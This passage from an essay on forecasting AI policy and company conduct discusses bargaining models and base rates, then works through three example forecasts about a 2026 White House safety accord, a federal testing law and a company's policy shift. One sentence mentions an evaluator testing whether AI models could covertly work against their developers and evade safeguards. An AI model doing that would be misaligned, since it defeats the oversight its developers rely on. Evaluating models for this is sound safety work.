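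Green and Armstrong were also testing methods that they recommend. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a comment on Green's first study, argues that the design favoured game theory, so role-playing's real advantage was probably larger. But the descriptions and roles were written after the conflicts were over, and a writer who knows the outcome may stress the facts that led to it. Someone preparing a role-play about next year's AI bill can't know which facts those will be. The tests also covered only what the parties decided, not whether anyone carried out the decision, so a role-play could help with the second step of the safety-report forecast but not with whether the staff finish in time.

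### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining models

The game theorists in Green's tests forecast poorly, but they were using their judgement, not running a common model, so the result does not settle whether game theory can forecast. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has built game-theory models and defends them in *Judging Judgment* (2010). Experts on a dispute list everyone who can affect the result and place each participant's position on a scale from 0 to 100. They also estimate each participant's influence and salience, which is how much the participant cares about this issue compared with others. The newest model adds flexibility, the participant's willingness to compromise to reach agreement. The computer then simulates rounds of bargaining in which the positions shift.

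A much simpler forecast uses the same inputs and no bargaining. It is the average position, weighted by influence and salience:

forecast = Σ(influence × salience × position) / Σ(influence × salience)

Suppose a rule on AI testing could be anywhere from voluntary (0) to strict (100). The companies have influence 60, salience 80 and position 20; the agency has 40, 90 and 80; and the president has 100, 20 and 40. Multiplying influence by salience gives weights of 4,800, 3,600 and 2,000, and the forecast is the weighted average of the positions, about 45. The president has the most influence but the least weight because he cares so little about the issue.

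The often-quoted 90% accuracy rate for the models comes from a study by Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. The experts who supplied the inputs also pointed in the right direction about 90% of the time, but the model predicted the exact outcome about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts. Feder also found that when the two disagreed, the model was right. The CIA has released a list of the questions, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, but by 2010 it had not released the dates of the forecasts, so outsiders could not check the record properly.

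Tetlock called the record impressive but objected that a 90% hit rate means nothing without a benchmark, since anyone can achieve it by predicting no rain in Phoenix every day. He also suspected that the model did no better than averaging. Bueno de Mesquita replied that journals had published hundreds of his forecasts before the outcomes were known, and that several of these studies had a co-author who supported a rival model. He also ran the comparisons Tetlock had asked for, and the table gives the average errors on a scale of 0 to 100.

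| What the model predicted | Simple rule | Model's error | Rule's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How democratic about 100 countries were, 1981–1990 | Same as in 1980 | 16 | 8 |
| The same, 1991–2000 | Same as in 1980 | 20 | 26 |
| The same, 2001–2008 | Same as in 1980 | 19 | 29 |
| 9 European Union decisions with complete data | Weighted average | 8.9 | 11.8 |
| 37 EU decisions with no earlier policy to fall back on | Weighted average | 16.9 | 19.4 |
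| All 162 EU decisions | Weighted average | 22.8 | 22.5 |

The democracy results are not real forecasts. Bueno de Mesquita used only data from 1980, but he designed the model and the rule for estimating flexibility decades later, when he knew that the Cold War had ended and many countries had become democracies. Any rule that predicted no change was bound to do badly over that period.

The EU results are more informative. On all 162 decisions, the model had no clear advantage over the weighted average, which supports an earlier finding by the political scientist Christopher Achen. Bueno de Mesquita argues that most of these decisions involved more cooperation than his model assumes and that he had no estimates of flexibility for them. That may be right, but he chose the narrower sets himself, and nine decisions is a small sample. When he replaced the experts' flexibility estimates for those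 nine with a constant, the average error rose from 8.9 to 21.9. Much of the model's accuracy therefore depends on the experts' estimates. A forecaster without the software can still ask people who know a dispute where each participant stands and how much each one cares, then calculate the weighted average. This may be more reliable than asking them who will win.

### Questions about AI

A forecaster's record on AI capability is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI policy or company conduct. Technical progress mostly determines whether a model will reach a given score by June, while the developer's decision to publish the test results by then depends on lawyers, rivals and the chief executive's attention. Somebody who correctly predicted the rise of AI agents in 2026 might still have been surprised that the Commerce Department shut off a model and then relented within three weeks. Published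 scores that combine both kinds of question don't show how well a forecaster does on each.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, also mixes predictions about capability with predictions about institutions. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, leads an uncontrolled race to build superhuman AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the scenario with predicting the fast spread of coding agents in early 2026 and something like the fight over Fable. Only the second prediction is about institutions. "Something like" is also a loose standard, and the blog's author co-wrote the scenario. A long story contains dozens of claims about what companies and governments will do, so a few matches picked out afterwards do not give a success rate. Someone would have to list every institutional claim and count the misses as well.

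Astral Codex Ten describes *Plan A*, which the same group released in July 2026, as a wish list in which America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they plausibly would. It is not meant as a prediction. In the scenario, an American president proposes that the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. China agrees because it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

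A forecaster can use this as a conditional estimate. If there is a 6% chance that America makes such an offer and carries it through, the chance of a joint regime is only 3%, even if China would accept half the time. Plan A also largely treats each government as a unitary actor. In the plan, the two governments tell chip companies whom they may supply, but official approval of the H200 sales to China did not quickly lead to shipments. Plan A considers cheating between governments carefully, but mostly assumes that the American government agrees internally. Pitz and Ferraz distinguish the path that actors would take if they all followed their preferences from the path that an analyst thinks most likely. Plan A describes neither, because it assumes that one actor is unusually wise.

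Detailed scenarios can also distort the forecasts of people who read them. Tetlock asked some of his experts how likely Canada was to break up, then split the possibilities into branches with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. Their probabilities added up to 1 for the simple question, but to an average of 1.58 for the branches, and to 2.09 among the foxes. When the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Forecasters who want to learn from *AI 2027* or *Plan A* can guard against this distortion by writing down their own estimates before reading them, and afterwards changing those estimates only for a reason they can name.

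AI forecasting systems need the same checks as human forecasters. A system's average score may come mainly from questions about prices or sport, and its training data may include the answers to old questions. A useful test compares its forecasts with the base rate on institutional questions whose answers nobody could have known when it made the forecasts.

AI policy and company conduct have produced too few independent outcomes to rank forecasting methods on them. Suppose one method's Brier score is better than another's by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. It would take about 225 independent questions to reduce the standard error to 0.01, half the size of the difference. The cases above include four company stoppages and six Commerce Department decisions, and several of those shared a cause. A forecaster can build a better record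 by writing down three numbers for every institutional question before it resolves: the base rate, their own estimate, and the average estimate of several people who have not discussed it. After 50 questions, the forecaster should at least be able to tell whether their own estimates are much worse than the base rates.

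## Three worked forecasts

The methods described so far fit together into one procedure.

1. Fix the wording. State the event, the deadline and the evidence that would count, so that people who disagree about the chances will still agree about the result.
2. Name the people who must act, and anyone who can stop them.
3. Take a base rate from comparable cases.
4. Count the steps that remain, and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded.
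5. Adjust the base rate for favourable conditions, such as a rehearsal or spare time. The step-by-step estimate probably includes them already.
6. Check for other routes to the same outcome, and for shared causes that could make several steps succeed or fail together.
7. Record the estimate and what would change it.

The forecasts below cover a pledge by six companies, a possible law and a claim about a company's intentions. The probabilities are illustrative judgements unless a source is named.

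### Will all six companies name an auditor on time?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it too, and make a board committee responsible for all three. The accord creates no legal duties. It also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

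The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force set some at a meeting with the companies. The table follows CNA's account (2026), which lists xAI among the signatories under SpaceX.

| Milestone | Deadline | Wording | What outsiders could see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | A company statement |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | The auditor's name |
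| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | The announcement |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" | The standards, if published |
| Have a board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" | A company statement |

A company breaks its word if it agrees to hire an auditor and doesn't, but not if it only aims to hold a meeting and fails. But "will aim to" comes from the White House statement and "agreed to" is CNA's own phrase, so the contrast may partly reflect the reporter's wording. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) applies "will aim" to all the measures. Since neither promise carries a penalty, the verb should change an estimate by only a few percentage points. The forecast should be about whether the event happens.

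A workable question is whether, by 31 December 2026, each of the six will have publicly named an outside organisation that has agreed to assess its safety controls. The wording is "agreed to assess" because "hired" could exclude some of the most likely candidates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". The question doesn't require a finished audit because, as Faisal notes, the deadline covers only the hiring.

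Each company needs someone who can approve the agreement, an evaluator with staff to spare, and lawyers who will let it publish the evaluator's name. No company needs another's consent. OpenAI has made the most public progress. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which OpenAI says support its commitments under the accord. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

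The earlier starting estimate was 70% for a verifiable pledge to give named evaluators continuing access within six months. Two conditions from the checklist favour the companies. They can choose any evaluator and method (a multiplier of 1.2), and several have worked with evaluators before (1.3). METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all given it access. Together, the multipliers raise the odds from 2.33 to 3.64 and the probability to 78%. The companies have less than six months, but an agreement requires less than continuing access, so 0.8 is a reasonable average for one company.

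That 0.8 combines doing something with showing it. Suppose each company has a 0.9 chance of reaching an agreement in time and, if it does, a 0.89 chance of publishing the name. The chance of public evidence is then 0.9 × 0.89, or 0.8. If the companies act independently, the chance of public evidence from all six is

0.8⁶ = 0.26

The chance that all six have an auditor, whether or not outsiders can tell, is 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The most likely result is that exactly five of the six name one, with a probability of 0.39. A news report could then truthfully say that nearly all the companies had complied, although the answer to the question would be no.

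The companies are unlikely to act independently, because they share a deadline, a task force and an audience. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the December meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that the task force follows up by asking every company for a name, in which case each has a 0.95 chance of publishing one. Without the follow-up, each has a chance of 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the chance for all six is now

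⅔ × 0.95⁶ + ⅓ × 0.5⁶ = 0.50

The companies also differ, so the next table gives each one its own figures while keeping the average of 0.8 and the two-thirds chance of a follow-up.

| Company | Main reason for the estimate | With follow-up | Without | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Has announced four evaluators | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Anthropic | Its evaluators have started work | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
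| Google | Belongs to the Frontier Model Forum | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Meta | Belongs to the Frontier Model Forum | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Has given METR access before | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Nvidia | Is mainly a chip company | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

The Forum matters because Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through it, and neither xAI nor Nvidia was among the six members mentioned earlier. Multiplying the chances in each column gives 0.63 with a follow-up and 0.01 without, so the overall chance is about 0.42. The overall chance cannot exceed 0.58, the chance for the least likely company, however strong the shared pressure is. A forecaster with a spare hour should therefore use it to research Nvidia and xAI, since more reading about OpenAI could hardly raise the total.

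The Forum could also arrange a single auditor for every company that lacks one. Lawyers might resist because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If this route works in 5% of the cases where the main route fails, it adds 0.05 × 0.58, or about 3 percentage points, and the final estimate is about 45%.

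On 4 December the deadline was still 27 days away, so the forecast could not yet be scored. A forecast of 45% will have a Brier score of 0.30 if all six companies name an auditor and 0.20 if they don't. If five have named one by 20 December, the estimate should rise to about 60%. If two still haven't named one on 29 December, it should fall below 10%.

The board committee's January meeting is an even clearer example of the gap between doing something and doing it publicly, because a committee can meet without telling anybody. If each company has an 85% chance of holding the meeting and a 50% chance of announcing it once it is held, and the companies act independently, there is a 38% chance that all six meet but a 0.6% chance that all six meet and announce it.

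The error most likely to mislead a forecaster here is leaving "auditor" vague and deciding afterwards what it meant. OpenAI's agreements show how easily that could happen. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, which is close to what the accord calls for. Goodfire will help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If another company announced only an arrangement like Goodfire's, people would disagree about whether it counted. A forecaster can test the wording now by showing two colleagues the OpenAI announcement and asking which of the four evaluators qualify, then revise the wording if their answers differ.

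### Will federal law require testing by the end of 2027?

The second question is whether, on 31 December 2027, a US federal law will require the largest AI developers to test frontier models for serious dangers before releasing them. The duty must already apply on that date. The accord would not count, nor would the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026, since Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the review gives the government no power to block a release.

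Several proposals come close to what the question requires.

| Proposal | Form | What it would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Principles for a bill | Testing, with audits to verify safeguards before release |
| Anthropic's proposal | Draft shown to lawmakers | Testing and periodic independent evaluation |
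| Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act | Proposal within a wider framework | A process for testing and verifying models, led by the federal standards agency NIST |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in both chambers | A pause in advanced development until a new agency exists |

Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". However, an audit or a continuing assessment may take place after release, so whether the bill satisfied the question would depend on its final text.

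Cantwell's framework is a closer match. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* says that independent audits would have to verify a developer's safeguards before release. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and her party's victory in November gives her a chance to chair it, though someone still has to turn her principles into a bill.

The number of proposals is a poor guide to the chance of a law. The earlier estimate for one AI safety bill was 5% within a year. If five bills each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one passed would be 23%, but these bills compete for the same committee time and need the same president's signature. Unpassed bills also lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, so these will have to start again.

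A better starting point is the earlier estimate of 12% for any binding safety law for frontier developers in 2027. It can be split into a 20% chance that both chambers pass a bill and a 60% chance that a bill they pass becomes law. The next table adds the remaining steps, with a low and a high estimate for each.

| Step, if the earlier ones succeed | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
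| Both chambers pass a binding safety bill in 2027 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| The president signs it, or it becomes law anyway | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The law requires testing before release | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The duty begins by 31 December 2027 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| No court has suspended the duty on that date | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| All five | 0.2% | 1.4% | 7% |

**Passage.** Democrats will control both chambers but will still need some Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. Some Republicans are willing to provide them. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Senators then left for the pre-election recess without advancing a broad AI package, according to MeriTalk. The main obstacle may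 be what happens to state laws. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. That aim appeals to many Republicans, but Democrats have just won control of more states that could write such rules.

**Signature.** The White House has said plainly that it prefers voluntary measures. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The table uses Trump's chance of signing a bill that has already passed. This is probably higher than the 20% someone might give if asked only whether he would sign an AI safety bill, because a bill that had passed would have Republican votes and would probably override some state laws, which he has wanted for a year. He could also let it become law without signing it. The accord says that it "may make sense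 to codify these steps", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

**Start date.** Casual forecasts omit this step most often. Cantwell's plan requires NIST to write standards first, and Anthropic's requires evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. Agencies have met fewer than half of the deadlines that Congress sets for new rules. Under the EU's AI Act, the duties of general-purpose model developers began a year after the law entered into force. If Congress passed a law in July 2027 with the same delay, nobody would have to test anything until July 2028.

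**Legal challenges.** A developer might argue that the law forces it to publish opinions about its products, and a state might challenge the law for overriding its own rules. Few cases would reach a final judgment by the end of 2027, so the danger is a temporary order that suspends the duty. If the law passed late in the year, there would be little time even to get a temporary order. The largest companies are also less likely than usual to sue, since Anthropic has been promoting its own bill and OpenAI has called for common standards.

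The high and low totals exaggerate the uncertainty, because each assumes that the forecaster was wrong in the same direction five times. The central total has the opposite problem, because it ignores events that would affect several steps together. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe AI accident in 2027, and that after one the chance of a safety law is 0.5, the chance that it requires testing is 0.7, the chance that the duty begins in time is 0.4, and the chance that it survives in court is 0.95. These multiply to 0.13. To keep the average chance of a law at 12%, its chance without an accident has to be about 0.08, and the product of all the steps is then 0.009. The overall probability is

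0.1 × 0.13 + 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.02

So a range of 1 to 5% seems reasonable, with 2% as the best estimate. Well over half of that probability comes from the scenario with an accident. The defence bill is another route, but a testing duty added to it at the last minute would need an unusually early start date to matter.

A few developments would justify a large change in the estimate. If by June 2027 the Senate had passed a bill that required testing and took effect 90 days after enactment, the remaining steps might be passage by the House (probability 0.8), approval by the president (0.6), enactment by the beginning of October (0.7) and surviving any court challenge (0.9). Multiplying these probabilities would raise the estimate to 30%. If a bill merely gained 50 more co-sponsors, the estimate should hardly change.

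The easiest mistake here is to forecast whether the bill will pass instead of when the duty will begin. A forecaster who did so would answer 6% (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5) and might take a signing in November 2027 as confirmation, even though the duty began a year later. The clause to check is the one that sets the start date. A bill with a full year's delay will be too late unless it becomes law before the end of 2026, however popular it becomes afterwards.

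### Was a surprising reversal planned?

The third question is about the past. When a company appears to reverse its position, observers often suspect that it intended to do so all along. Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should strengthen that suspicion:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there was a plan / chance of the evidence if there was not)

Anthropic's position on state AI laws is an example. In June 2026 the company wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". In October it was showing lawmakers a draft federal bill that would override certain state laws, including some in California, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A suspicious reader might conclude that the company had supported state authority in June only to gain credibility for a bill that would weaken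 it.

This may not be a reversal, so the wording needs fixing first. The June sentence made state authority depend on the absence of a strong federal law, and the October draft proposed a federal law. Whether the proposal was strong is a matter of opinion. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Here, "planned" means that by June the company's leaders had already decided to seek a federal law overriding state laws, and had chosen their June wording to prepare for it.

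Nobody has counted how many corporate reversals were planned in this sense, so the prior of 0.1 is only illustrative. It is low because outsiders tend to see more coordination than there is, and companies have many other reasons to reverse a decision, such as new staff or political trouble in Washington.

The condition in the June sentence is evidence for a plan. Leaders who already intended to seek a federal law would very probably have left room for it, say with a chance of 0.9. Leaders with no such intention might have added the same condition out of ordinary caution, with a chance of 0.3. The evidence is therefore three times as likely under a plan. Out of 100 similar cases, 10 would be planned and 9 of those would contain such a condition, while 90 would be unplanned and 27 of those would contain one. The chance of a plan, given the condition, is

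9 / (9 + 27) = 0.25

So the theory is still probably false, even though the evidence favours it by three to one. The result also depends heavily on the prior. The same evidence would raise a prior of 2% to 6%, and a prior of 30% to 56%. Two people may therefore disagree about whether Anthropic planned its change even if they agree completely about how strong the June sentence is as evidence.

Other facts fit both explanations equally well, even if they sound suspicious. The draft might benefit Anthropic, and the company promoted it quietly, but companies usually promote bills that would benefit them and often show drafts to lawmakers before publishing them. If a quiet approach has a 0.8 chance under either explanation, it would appear in 8 of the 10 planned cases and 72 of the 90 unplanned ones. The chance of a plan is then 8/80, the same 0.1 as before. Collecting 20 facts of this kind would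 not change that chance.

One part of the draft is evidence against a plan made by June. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, but no other department could suspend one. In June, Anthropic had lost the use of its two newest models for nearly three weeks because of a letter from Commerce. Sending such decisions to a judge looks like a response to that. If the rule is half as likely under a plan made by June as under a later change of mind, the odds of such a plan fall from 1/3 to 1/6, and its probability falls from 25% to 14%.

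Reports that repeat the same source also count as one piece of evidence. CNA's article repeats a Politico story based on three people with knowledge of the matter, and a dozen other outlets repeating it would still depend on the same three people. Someone who counted the June sentence twice because two newspapers quoted it would multiply the odds by nine instead of three and reach 50%.

Better evidence may exist. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft followed a policy framework it had released earlier in the year. If that framework came out before the June statement and already proposed overriding state laws, the company had held both positions openly, so it neither reversed its position nor kept one secret. A memo from May describing the June statement as preparation for the bill would be strong evidence of a plan, because such a memo would be very unlikely to exist without a plan.

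For many forecasts, it hardly matters whether Anthropic planned its October position. Suppose the chance that it will oppose a new state AI law in 2027 is 70% if it had a plan and 40% if it did not. With a 14% chance of a plan, the forecast is 0.14 × 0.7 + 0.86 × 0.4, or 44%. A forecaster who never considered a plan would say 40%. Finding out what the state law says would probably improve the forecast more.

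The most common mistake among people who suspect a plan is to ask how well each fact fits the plan without asking how likely that fact would be if there were no plan. A sign of this mistake is that every new fact seems to raise their estimate, which cannot happen in correct reasoning because if finding something would raise the probability, failing to find it must lower it. Had Anthropic supported state authority in June without any condition, the chance of a plan would have fallen from 10% to about 1.6% (1 of the 64 cases with no condition). A forecaster who would have dismissed unconditional support as a disguise would be ignoring that evidence.
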